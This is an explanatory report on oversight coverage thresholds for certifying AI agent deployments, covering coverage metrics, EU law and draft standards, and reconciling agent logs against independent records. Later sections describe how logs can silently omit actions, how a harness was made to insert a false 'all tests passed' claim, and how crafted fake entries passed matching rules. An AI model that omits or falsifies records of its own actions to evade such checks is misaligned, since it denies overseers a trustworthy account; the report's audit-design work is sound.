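# Oversight coverage thresholds as a condition for certifying AI deployments

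## What is an oversight coverage threshold, and does any certificate require one?

An oversight coverage threshold is the minimum share of an AI system's actions that its operator must record, monitor or review before a certifier will approve the system. For instance, a certifier might require usable records for 99.9% of actions. The idea applies particularly to AI agents because they can move money, alter files or send messages as well as produce text.

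*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions across connected tools and data sources, with people less involved in the intermediate steps. Its examples include agents that answer customers, screen job applicants, write software and process invoices. A customer-service agent might look up an order, issue a refund and write to the customer after a single request. Each of those steps is an action. A run is one continuous execution of the agent on a task, and it usually contains many actions.

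People do not watch most of these steps as they happen, so anyone who later wants to know what the agent did has to work from records. A record is a log entry showing, at the least, that a certain action took place. The operator, the organisation that runs the deployment, normally keeps the log, and customers, insurers and regulators can rarely inspect it. Certification is one way to deal with this. A certifier checks the deployment against published rules and grants a certificate, which it can later suspend or withdraw. Outsiders then rely on the certificate instead of doing their own inspection.

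A coverage threshold is one condition that such rules could contain. The actions that the rules oblige the operator to count are the policy-relevant actions, and coverage is a fraction of them:

coverage = policy-relevant actions that received the required oversight ÷ all policy-relevant actions

If there are N policy-relevant actions and the threshold is t, the operator can leave up to (1 − t) × N of them uncovered and still pass. Deciding which actions to count is harder than applying the formula, and formal metrics exist for making that decision.

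### Four kinds of coverage

"Coverage" can refer to four different quantities, and a deployment can do very well on one of them and badly on another.

Recording coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. If an agent sends 100 emails and the log contains 97 of them, recording coverage is 97%.

Audit-grade coverage is the share of an agent's actions that have an audit-grade record. Such a record contains every field an auditor needs to establish what the agent did, on whose authority and whether the action met policy, and it is protected against later change. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical example of a record that falls short. A firm's policy is that a person must approve each external email with an attachment, and that an authorization server (the system that issues permissions) must hold the approval. The agent's log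 entry for one such email names no permission and lacks the identifier that would link it to other systems' logs. The firm has also lost the authorization server's log for that hour. An auditor can see that the agent sent the email but cannot tell whether anyone approved it, so the email counts towards recording coverage but not audit-grade coverage.

Monitoring coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that an automated monitor examines. A program that checks every outgoing payment against a list of approved suppliers, and nothing else, gives 100% monitoring coverage of payments and 0% of file edits. Review coverage is the share that a person examines. A clerk who examines 50 of 2,000 payments gives 2.5% review coverage of payments.

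Audit-grade coverage can never exceed recording coverage, since an audit-grade record is still a record. The other kinds of coverage have no such fixed order. A monitor can check an action as it happens and store nothing, and a complete log can go unread. An operator who advertises "99.9% coverage" without naming the kind therefore tells a buyer very little, since the log could be nearly complete and no person may ever have looked at it.

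### The deployment in the worked examples

All the worked examples use the same invented deployment, in which a firm's agent takes 2,000,000 policy-relevant actions in 30 days. Of these, 1,900,000 are reads, such as opening an invoice or a customer's file. Another 98,000 are changes inside the firm's own systems, such as correcting a supplier's address. The remaining 2,000 are payments.

Suppose the certifier requires 99.9% recording coverage over the 30 days. That allows 0.1% of the 2,000,000 records, or 2,000, to be missing. The firm made 2,000 payments that month, so it could lose the record of every payment and keep its certificate.

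| Class of action | Actions in 30 days | Missing records if the gaps fall evenly | Missing records if every gap is a payment | Recording coverage in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 1,900,000 | 1,900 | 0 | 100% |
| Changes | 98,000 | 98 | 0 | 100% |
| Payments | 2,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0% |
| All actions | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 99.9% |

The certifier sees only the bottom row, which is the same in both cases. The second case can arise without bad faith. An agent usually reaches each outside system through separate connecting software, so if logging fails in the payment connector, only the payment records will have gaps.

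Even with an overall threshold of 99.99%, the firm can still miss 200 records, and if all of them were payments, one payment in ten would go unrecorded. To guarantee that no more than two payments go unrecorded, a single overall threshold would have to be 99.9999%, which permits only two missing records of any kind. It is simpler to measure each class separately. A class with its own coverage figure is a stratum, and a 99.9% threshold on the payments stratum permits at most two missing payments, however many reads go unrecorded.

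The kind of coverage the certifier asks for also matters at this scale. If a person needed 30 seconds to review each action, reviewing all 2,000,000 would take about 16,700 hours, the monthly work of roughly a hundred full-time staff. Reviewing only the 2,000 payments would take about 17 hours. A certifier could plausibly require that 99.9% of actions be recorded, but requiring human review of 99.9% of actions in every class would make the agent pointless.

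### What the EU AI Act requires

None of the laws, standards and drafts described below sets, in its publicly available text, a minimum share of an agent's actions that an operator must record, monitor or review. Publishers sell the full text of several of the standards, so those may contain a minimum that isn't public.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is the most important of these texts because it is binding and includes a system of third-party checks. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act does not legally define "agent" and regulates "AI systems" whatever their architecture. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or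 a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws (Annex I), or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice (Annex III).

This leaves out a lot of agent activity. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens CVs as high-risk, but not one that checks invoices and triggers payments, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The firm in the worked examples could well have no duties under the articles that follow.

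The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the organisation that uses it to monitor its operation. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

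This is a design requirement, so it falls on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market and must build in the ability to log. The Act places a separate duty on the deployer, its word for the organisation that uses the system and the nearest equivalent of an operator here. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system's operation and keep the logs it generates, where those logs are under their control, for at least six months. The Act gives no figure for how much of the system's activity must be logged. A log that missed half of the relevant events would presumably fail the test of appropriateness, but whoever assesses the system would have to judge whether one that missed a thousandth of them would also fail.

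The European Commission's *Article 14* similarly requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Depending on what the risks justify, a deployer could satisfy this with a person who reviews every action or with one who watches a dashboard and opens one case in a thousand.

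The one exception, and the closest the Act comes to a coverage requirement, is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. In this report's terms, that is 100% review coverage by two people for a single stratum. Article 12 also requires the logs of such systems to identify the people who did the verifying. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Because the rule covers a narrow class of high-stakes decisions and has no tolerance for missed reviews, it offers no precedent for a figure like 99.9%.

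These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market or in service when its date arrives comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

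The same amendment adds an Annex XIV to the Act, which lists the types of AI system that notified bodies can seek designation to assess. Some high-risk systems need an assessment by one of these bodies, which are independent organisations designated by member states. One of the annex's codes covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", so the EU could have designated certifiers for some agents within a few years. They would assess logging and oversight against the general wording of Articles 12 and 14 and whatever technical standards exist by then.

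### The draft logging standards

A numerical threshold would most naturally appear in technical standards, which are meant to turn general legal wording into requirements that an engineer can build to and an assessor can test. The recitals to the July 2026 amendment list the late arrival of these standards among the reasons for change.

Two drafts deal with logging. The European one, which supports Article 12, is *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), numbered prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft that is not yet a European standard. In January 2026 the working version still covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the draft that the two bodies sent out for comment in May covers only logging. Its table of contents lists requirements for choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, and storing and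 protecting the logs. It also lists a clause that ties general logging requirements to "levels of traceability". If the draft sets a minimum share, that clause is a likely place for it, but the public preview ends before the requirements begin. Zhao, who could not read the full text either, found the draft listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The public entry for it from DIN, the German standards institute, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists 7 October 2026 as the end of the public comment period. This entry, too, omits the requirement clauses, so the draft could still set a figure for review.

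The European logging draft refers to an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* reproduces its abstract, which lists common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. National bodies voted on an earlier version between November 2025 and February 2026, and the document reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. Zhao had no access to this text. The abstract mentions no share, though an abstract might omit one.

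The reliance on risk management gives some reason to doubt that either logging draft sets a universal percentage. Under this approach, the provider decides which events matter for a particular system and logs those. The provider would then both choose the events that coverage is measured against and report the result, so a fixed percentage would mean something different for every system.

### Management standards, internet drafts and agent certificates

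ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard already in force, specifies requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). A management system is an organisation's set of internal policies, responsibilities and procedures. Europe has since adopted the standard, and a Slovenian edition of the European version appeared in May 2026. A certificate against a management standard concerns how an organisation governs its AI work, so a firm could hold one that reflects well-run logging procedures even in a month when its payment connector recorded nothing. The catalogue entry does not mention any share of actions that must be overseen, but it also does not reproduce the standard's clauses.

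The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a September 2026 working-group draft that deals directly with agent identity, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). By Zhao's account, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, which expose later alteration, and lists seven minimum fields for them. The fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of a message. If the firm in the worked examples logged only those fields, it could reach 100% recording coverage of its payments without recording whom it had paid, and its audit-grade coverage could be zero. AIMS also leaves the criteria for compliance to each deployment, so a universal threshold would not fit well with its approach. AIMS is an Internet-Draft, so it is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

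A second draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), proposes separate types of record for exchanges with users, actions, delegation of authority from one party to another, and changes to an agent's permissions. The outside services that an agent calls would also keep records, and the record store would be logically separate from the agent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz ask for stronger protection of "consequential" records, a distinction close to the one between payments and reads, but they set no minimum share for any class. Their May 2026 version was due to expire on 19 November 2026, and its intended status was informational, so it was not on course to become a binding internet standard.

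None of the sources above describes the requirements of AIUC-1 or similar certification schemes for AI agents, so it is unclear whether any of these schemes sets a coverage threshold. It is also unclear whether the unpublished clauses of the logging and oversight drafts, or the full text of ISO/IEC 42001, set one. A definite answer would require checking the current text of each.

The closest this literature comes to a coverage condition is a rule for auditors, which is stricter than a threshold. Zhao proposes that an auditor should accept the claim "every action of this kind met the policy" only with evidence that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. If that evidence is missing and no violation has been found, the auditor should call the claim undecidable. Zhao presents this as a method for checking claims, not as a standard, and does not cover sampling. Under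 this rule, an auditor of the invented deployment could not confirm that all 2,000 payments met policy if even one lacked a record, whereas a 99.9% threshold on payments would allow two without records.

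## What counts as a covered action?

To calculate coverage, a certifier must decide which actions belong in the total and what a record must contain for its action to count as covered. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for judging the records and leaves the choice of actions largely to each deployment. It starts from what an auditor needs to establish about an action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

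### Complete and incomplete records

Their Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is another name for recording coverage:

ACR = policy-relevant actions with at least one field in the record ÷ all policy-relevant actions

A field is a single item of information in a log, such as the time of a payment or its recipient. One surviving field is enough for ACR, so an entry that gives only the name of the tool counts as much as one that also gives the payee, the amount and the approval. Nian and colleagues add Record Fidelity (RF) to measure how much of each record survives:

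RF = average, over all recorded actions, of (required fields present ÷ required fields)

The required fields here are the fewest needed to reconstruct the action's effect on the outside world. A certifier would probably want more. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, includes a sample log entry for one tool call. The entry identifies the session, the agent's plan, the tool and the capability token (the credential that permits the call). It also gives the version of the policy that authorised the call and the number of times the plan had changed since the user approved it.

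RF is a poor basis for a certificate because it is an average. Suppose each payment record needs ten fields. If every record lacks only the approver, RF is 90%, but no record is complete and an auditor cannot fully check any payment. RF is also 90% if nine-tenths of the records are complete and the rest contain nothing useful, but in that case an auditor can check nine payments in ten.

Audit-grade coverage avoids this problem because it gives no credit for partial records:

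audit-grade coverage = policy-relevant actions with every required field in the record ÷ all policy-relevant actions

The required fields here are the longer list for an audit-grade record, and the record must be protected as before. Nian and colleagues did not propose this formula, which is a stricter version of their metrics.

If RF uses the same list of fields, it does set a lower limit on the share of complete records. If each record needs at most K fields, an incomplete record loses at least 1/K of its score, so at least 1 − K × (1 − RF) of the recorded actions have complete records. With ten fields, an RF of 90% doesn't guarantee that any record is complete, and guaranteeing that 99.9% are complete would require an RF of at least 99.99%.

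### Why one missing field matters

The policies that Nian and colleagues consider are structural, meaning that a program can check them against the record. One example is a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. The check has three possible results: the record shows compliance, it shows a violation, or the policy is undecidable because the record lacks something the check needs. The Structural Policy Decidability Rate (SPDR) is

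SPDR = policies that the record can settle either way ÷ all structural policies

A policy is undecidable, by their Proposition 1, if it requires a field that is missing from every record that could help decide it. The proof starts from the fact that an auditor needs all the required fields to decide the policy. The auditor can combine fields from several records, for example by taking the approver's name from the approval record rather than the payment record. But combining records can't supply a field that none of them contains.

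Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", but it matters a lot in practice because logging more events does not help. If the invented firm's log format has no field for an approver, an auditor cannot check whether a person approved any of the 2,000 payments, even if ACR is 100%. Nor can the auditor check any other rule that depends on the approver, such as a limit on how much each employee may approve.

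*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a log that lacked a field the researchers needed. For each call that the system declined, the log recorded the tool, a refusal code and the location of the faulty field. It deliberately omitted the arguments, the details that the model had supplied with the call, to keep model-written text out of the server's audit log. For ten days of measurement, the researchers could see that a required field was absent from a call but not where the model had put the information instead. They then added a temporary dump of the arguments. Omitting the arguments was reasonable for a production log, so a certifier who needs a particular field has to name it in advance.

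Proposition 1 applies only when the field is missing from every relevant record. If one payment record out of 2,000 named an approver, the proposition would no longer apply, although the other 1,999 payments would be just as hard to check. SPDR also has a limitation, because it counts policies rather than actions. A firm with 20 policies would still score 95% if it could not check its payment approvals. Audit-grade coverage handles both cases better because it tests the record of each action separately.

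### Context, responsibility and protection

An auditor can have a good record of each logged action and still misread what happened. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the modified version. Without those steps, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

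Lifecycle Phase Coverage (LPC) measures gaps of this kind. It divides a run into phases, which are stretches of consecutive steps of the same type:

LPC = phases identifiable from the record ÷ all phases

If the email run has five phases (query, blocked attempt, rewriting, approval and sending) and the log shows only the query and the sending, LPC is 40%. Because phases vary in length, Nian and colleagues also define Gap Burden (GB):

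GB = total number of steps, or total time, in the phases missing from the record

Two runs can both have an LPC of 90% even if one lacks a single step and the other lacks 1,000. LPC also cannot yet distinguish an action that nobody approved from one whose approval nobody recorded, because the log contains no approval phase in either case. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

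Attribution Completeness (AC) concerns responsibility:

AC = policy-relevant actions with a full responsibility chain in the record ÷ all policy-relevant actions

The chain runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person or organisation that set it in motion, for example from an outside service through a tool and two agents to an employee. Public descriptions of agents tend to describe this chain poorly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and found that 40 clearly described how the agent used tools and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. According to the review, knowing that an agent called an outside service does not reveal who authorised the call.

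Integrity Strength (IS) grades the protection of the record on four levels:

- Level 0 (none): someone can change entries without detection.
- Level 1 (append-only): nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds the individual entries.
- Level 2 (hash-chained): cryptographic fingerprints link the entries, so a change to one breaks the links that follow.
- Level 3 (signed): digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system.

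Signing a log after the fact does not show that it was accurate before it was signed, and even level 3 cannot reveal an action that was never logged.

### The threshold vector and the invented deployment

Nian and colleagues define auditability as a vector of seven thresholds:

θ = (τ_ACR, τ_RF, τ_LPC, τ_GB, τ_SPDR, τ_AC, τ_IS)

Each τ is the threshold for the metric in its subscript. An execution is auditable if its Gap Burden is no higher than τ_GB and each of the other six metrics is at least as high as its threshold, so a strong result on one metric cannot make up for a weak result on another. Nian and colleagues leave the threshold values to each deployment and say that they have no empirical guidance on how to set them. They have not yet fully audited a deployed system with these metrics, so it is unclear how well the seven work together.

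Suppose the firm in the invented deployment signs its log, and the required fields include the permission for each action but not every link in the responsibility chain. The 2,000,000 actions then break down as follows.

| What the record must contain | Actions that qualify | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field | 1,998,000 | 99.9% |
| All required fields | 1,840,000 | 92% |
| All required fields and the full responsibility chain | 1,200,000 | 60% |

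Recording coverage is 99.9% and audit-grade coverage is 92%. If each of the 158,000 incomplete records lacks one of ten fields, RF is 99.2%. The firm could truthfully advertise 99.9% coverage and 99.2% fidelity even though 160,000 actions had no audit-grade record.

Coverage could plausibly drop a lot when the certifier also asks for the full chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program from their own group that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, and signs the records, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But it captures only the immediate executor and the session, not the whole chain of delegation behind them. A firm using such a program could have excellent records of what its agents did but much poorer records of who started the work.

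The table also shows a weakness of separate thresholds. AC could be as high as 67.9% in this deployment, because some incomplete records might still contain a full chain. But an auditor who needs both a complete record and a full chain for the same action can use only 60% of the records, and neither AC nor audit-grade coverage gives that figure. A certifier who cares about both should make the chain a required field.

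### Which actions are policy-relevant

All of these shares depend on what the total includes. Nian and colleagues count tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations, but not the model's internal states. They say the deployment's context should determine exactly which actions count, independently of the policies under audit.

Small changes in a claim's wording can exclude many actions. In Zhao's email example, the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to a claim that an auditor could check, which is much more precise but covers only emails with attachments, in a single month, under one version of the policy.

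The invented firm might argue that reads are harmless and should not count. Excluding them would shrink the total from 2,000,000 actions to 100,000. If all 160,000 actions without audit-grade records were reads, audit-grade coverage would rise from 92% to 100% with no improvement in the logs. If instead the 2,000 actions missing from the log were the payments, recording coverage would fall from 99.9% to 98%. An operator could exploit the choice of what to count, but that choice changes the coverage figure even when everyone is honest.

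There is good reason to count at least some reads, because a read can matter as evidence even if no policy restricts reading. For example, one of Nian and colleagues' sample policies forbids an external network call after the agent accesses a certain class of data, unless the agent has first sanitised the data. To check the call, an auditor needs to know what the agent read before it.

Nian and colleagues also set ACR to 100% by convention when a run contains no policy-relevant actions, since nothing is missing. This is sensible in a formula but misleading on a certificate, because a firm that made no payments in a month would get a perfect score for payment logging. "No actions to measure" would be a more accurate entry.

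### Actions, runs or tokens

Nian and colleagues define auditability for a single execution, so a certifier who judges a whole month must either pool all the actions or count the runs that pass. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose the 2,000,000 actions come from 20,000 runs of 100 actions each. If the 2,000 unrecorded actions all fall in 20 runs, 99.9% of runs have a complete log. If they fall in 2,000 different runs, only 90% do. If the 160,000 actions without audit-grade records were spread evenly, with eight in each run, 92% of actions would have audit-grade records but no run would have them for all its actions.

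Run-level figures can also make coverage look better. In its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a monitor that examines a 25% sample of the exchanges in which agents on its most common internal software take actions. The monitor covers most of the prompts from that software because most transcripts contain many actions. If each action had an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor would examine at least one action in 94% of ten-action transcripts (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A developer could describe the same monitor as covering 25% of actions or reaching 94% of transcripts.

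Existing logs do not all support the same unit of counting. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logs of whole runs, of individual calls to models or tools, and of communication between agents or components. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed individual tool calls from the company's public interface because its researchers could not reliably group customers' requests into sessions. The paper acknowledges that this over-represented long workflows with many calls, such as repeated file edits. A certifier who counts actions will have the same problem, since one task with many actions can outweigh hundreds of short ones.

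The same deployment can pass or fail depending on which unit is counted. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for long-running agents, reports 3,797 tool calls and 24,035 entries in its main activity log over 23 days. If the log lost the entries for 20 tool calls, coverage would be 99.5% of tool calls but 99.9% of log entries.

Tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, are a worse unit for this purpose. An agent may use thousands of tokens to read a contract and very few to pay an invoice, so a token-based figure would give reading the contract far more weight. The count also depends on accounting conventions. *Transect* (2026), a tool for examining the records of long agent evaluations, offers one token total that includes all text stored for reuse and another that includes such text only up to the amount by which the agent's context has grown.

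The action is the best main unit for measuring coverage, because most policies permit or forbid particular actions. The share of runs with complete records is a useful second measure when an auditor has to reconstruct whole sequences of events.

### Retries, sub-agents and batches

Suppose 100 of the firm's 2,000 payments fail at the first attempt and succeed at the second. If the log contains only the successful attempts, it covers all the payments but 95.2% of the attempts (2,000 out of 2,100). The failed attempts can matter because a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through, and the retry then pays the supplier twice.

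Web software already has a convention for recording retries. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans*, part of a widely used set of formats for recording what software does, recommends a separate record for each attempt to send a web request and no additional record for the request as a whole. The format also numbers retries to distinguish them from first attempts. A certifier could likewise count each attempt in the total and require an identifier that links the attempts at one payment.

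A similar question arises when an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, which then makes its own tool calls. If the sub-agent makes 40 calls and the log records only the handover, coverage is 100% if only the handover counts as an action and 2.4% (1 out of 41) if the calls count too. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, advises customers to have the calling agent record the handover and the sub-agent record its own calls. It also warns that investigators cannot tell agents apart if their names are duplicated or missing.

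*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed sub-agent calls entirely. A coverage figure that left those calls out of the total would not have revealed the problem. Since a sub-agent can send an email or make a payment as easily as its parent, its calls should count individually.

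Human review also needs a counting rule. Zhao's sample policy lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single batch. If a clerk approves 50 payments with one click, all 50 or none could count as reviewed, depending on whether the rules require the clerk to have examined each one.

### Weighting by severity

So far each action has counted equally, so the invented firm could lose every payment record and still reach 99.9% coverage. Serious actions are also rare in practice. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic classified 0.8% of actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

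One remedy is to give each action a weight:

weighted coverage = total weight of covered actions ÷ total weight of all policy-relevant actions

The result depends heavily on the weights. Anthropic used its Claude model to score the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10. Suppose the certifier adopts that scale and gives a read a weight of 1, a change 5 and a payment 10. If the firm then loses the records of all 2,000 payments and nothing else, weighted coverage is still 99.2%, because a ten-point scale is too narrow to offset the firm's 950 reads for every payment. With weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, the same loss reduces coverage to 59%. Both sets of weights are defensible, and the certifier cannot determine from the logs which is right.

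Weighting is also difficult in practice. To weight an unrecorded payment by its amount, the certifier needs to know the amount, which is normally in the missing record. Automated risk scores introduce their own errors, and privacy constraints prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

If reads, changes and payments have separate thresholds, the certifier doesn't have to decide how many reads a payment is worth. Weights are easier to justify within a single class. For example, a certifier could weight payments by value, so that a missing record of a €500,000 payment counts for more than one of a €5 payment, provided the amounts come from a bank statement or another outside source.

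## How can a certifier tell that records are missing?

A log has no entry for an action that it missed, so a certifier can't find the gap by reading the log. Sampling from the log does not help either, because the sample can never include an unrecorded action. Audit-grade coverage is the product of two shares:

audit-grade coverage = recording coverage × share of recorded actions with an audit-grade record

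A sample from the log estimates only the share of recorded actions that have an audit-grade record. In the invented deployment, 1,840,000 of the 1,998,000 recorded actions have one, so a sample would give about 92.1%. If the firm had lost a random half of its log, a sample would still give about 92.1%, but audit-grade coverage would be about 46%.

Zhao notes that financial auditing standards separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records include every event). To test completeness, auditors start from an outside source, such as a confirmation from a customer, and trace it into the books. An agent's log has no outside source to check it against unless someone arranges one.

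### Why a signed log can still be incomplete

Zhao proves that an operator's own records can never establish that every action of a given kind met a policy. Under Zhao's rule, auditors judge such a claim supported, undecidable or, if the records establish a violation, contradicted.

The proof uses a simple model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave actions out of them but never invents any. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a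 true one.

If the same records could exist whether a claim is true or false, a sound rule must return "undecidable". The rule has to give the same verdict on the same records, so "supported" would be wrong if the claim were false, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it were true. For example, an agent's log might list two emails, both with approval. The log would be the same whether the agent sent only those two or also sent a third without approval and left it out, so a certifier can't tell from the log alone whether every email was approved.

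Under Zhao's coverage corollary, no sound rule can ever return "supported" if a violating action could always be added without changing the independent records that the auditor reads. This applies to every audit that relies only on the operator's log. Signatures, hash chains and lodging a fingerprint of the log with an outside party don't solve the problem, because an omitted action alters none of the entries that they protect.

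Zhao's proof concerns claims about every action, but the same reasoning applies to percentages. If the invented firm's log lists 2,000 payments, the agent may have made exactly 2,000, which means recording coverage of 100%, or 2,003, which means 99.85%. The log would be the same in both cases, so the certifier cannot tell from it whether the firm meets a 99.9% threshold.

The result shows that independent records are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. For example, actions might bypass the gateway. Contradicting a claim is easier than supporting it, because one email without an approval is enough to contradict it, provided the log of approvals is complete.

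### The fourth email

In one case Zhao describes, a firm's policy requires a person to approve external emails with attachments. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but it lists three such emails, while the mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. The authorization server holds no approval for the fourth.

The agent may have sent the email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao treats the verdict on this email as undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

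Suppose an independent record shows four emails sent from an account, and the agent's log contains only three of them. The log covers 75% of the agent's emails if the agent sent the fourth, and 100% if a person did. The independent record therefore has to show who took each action as well as what the action was. The simplest way for a certifier to ensure this is to require that the agent use accounts that no person shares.

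### Testing the problem on real agent software

Zhao did not test the method on a running agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on the records of coding agents. The software that runs such an agent, called a harness, carries out the model's tool calls and also writes the log. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote itself. A language model scored the frameworks and had to cite the relevant code. A model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that qualified.

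They then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, claiming that all software tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered records. Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. They asked three AI models and a panel of 20 people to identify the altered records. Three panel members judged each copy, and the majority decided.

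| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five genuine records. These figures apply to careful alterations, because Dai and colleagues refined each one until a model given both copies could not identify the altered copy more often than chance.

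Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Newer models might be better at detecting clumsy alterations, but a well-made omission leaves no evidence in the record.

The results were much better with a second record. Dai and colleagues made one from outside the harness, logging the traffic between harness and model as well as the machine's processes and file changes. A program then compared this record with the harness's own in both directions. In 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, the program found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed material flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

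The check for omitted material correctly flagged 15 of the unaltered records. They came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that Dai and colleagues had run exactly as released. Its records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and the missing calls came from 19 of the 28 runs. SWE-agent had refused most of these calls because the model sent several at once or included an argument it did not accept. It recorded neither the calls nor its refusals.

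SWE-agent's recording coverage was 91.0% if refused calls count as actions. If only calls that ran count, it was at least 99.5%, because only two of the missing calls are unexplained. A certifier would need to decide whether refused calls count before treating the gap as a failure.

### Reconciling two records

Dai and colleagues' comparison is a form of reconciliation, the method bookkeepers use to check their accounts against a bank statement. Suppose a certifier examines three days of changes that the invented firm's agent made to internal systems. The agent should reach those systems only through a gateway that another team runs. The agent's log has 9,800 entries, the gateway's log has 9,700, and 9,600 appear in both.

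| | In the gateway's log | Not in the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 9,600 | 200 |
| Not in the agent's log | 100 | Unknown |

The gateway's log contains 100 changes that are missing from the agent's log. If all 100 are genuine actions by the agent, its log covers at most 9,800 of 9,900 changes, or 99.0%. The certifier can then conclude that the firm has failed a 99.9% threshold without estimating anything.

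Checking in the other direction reveals 200 entries that are missing from the gateway's log. The gateway may have lost those records, or the agent may have reached the systems another way. The entries could also describe changes that never happened. Zhao's model excludes this possibility, but the false records in *Hearsay* illustrate it. The certifier needs to investigate, because if the agent can bypass the gateway, some actions could be missing from both logs.

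Matching has to be strict. Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to write false log entries that would pass. Of 100 attempts, 35 succeeded, all by repeating text the agent had already produced. This worked because several log entries could match the same ledger entry. They then changed the rules so that, with a narrow exception, each ledger entry could match only once, and the new rules caught all 50 attempts in a second round. Similarly, one line on a bank statement should not account for two payments in an agent's log.

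Matching entries in the gateway's log to entries in the agent's log is much easier when they share identifiers. If the certifier matches changes by their content instead, two identical corrections to different copies of a supplier's address might look like one action. Suppose 50 of the 100 gateway entries with no counterpart in the agent's log are wrongly matched to other entries there. Apparent coverage then rises from 99.0% to about 99.5%, even though the agent's log is no more complete.

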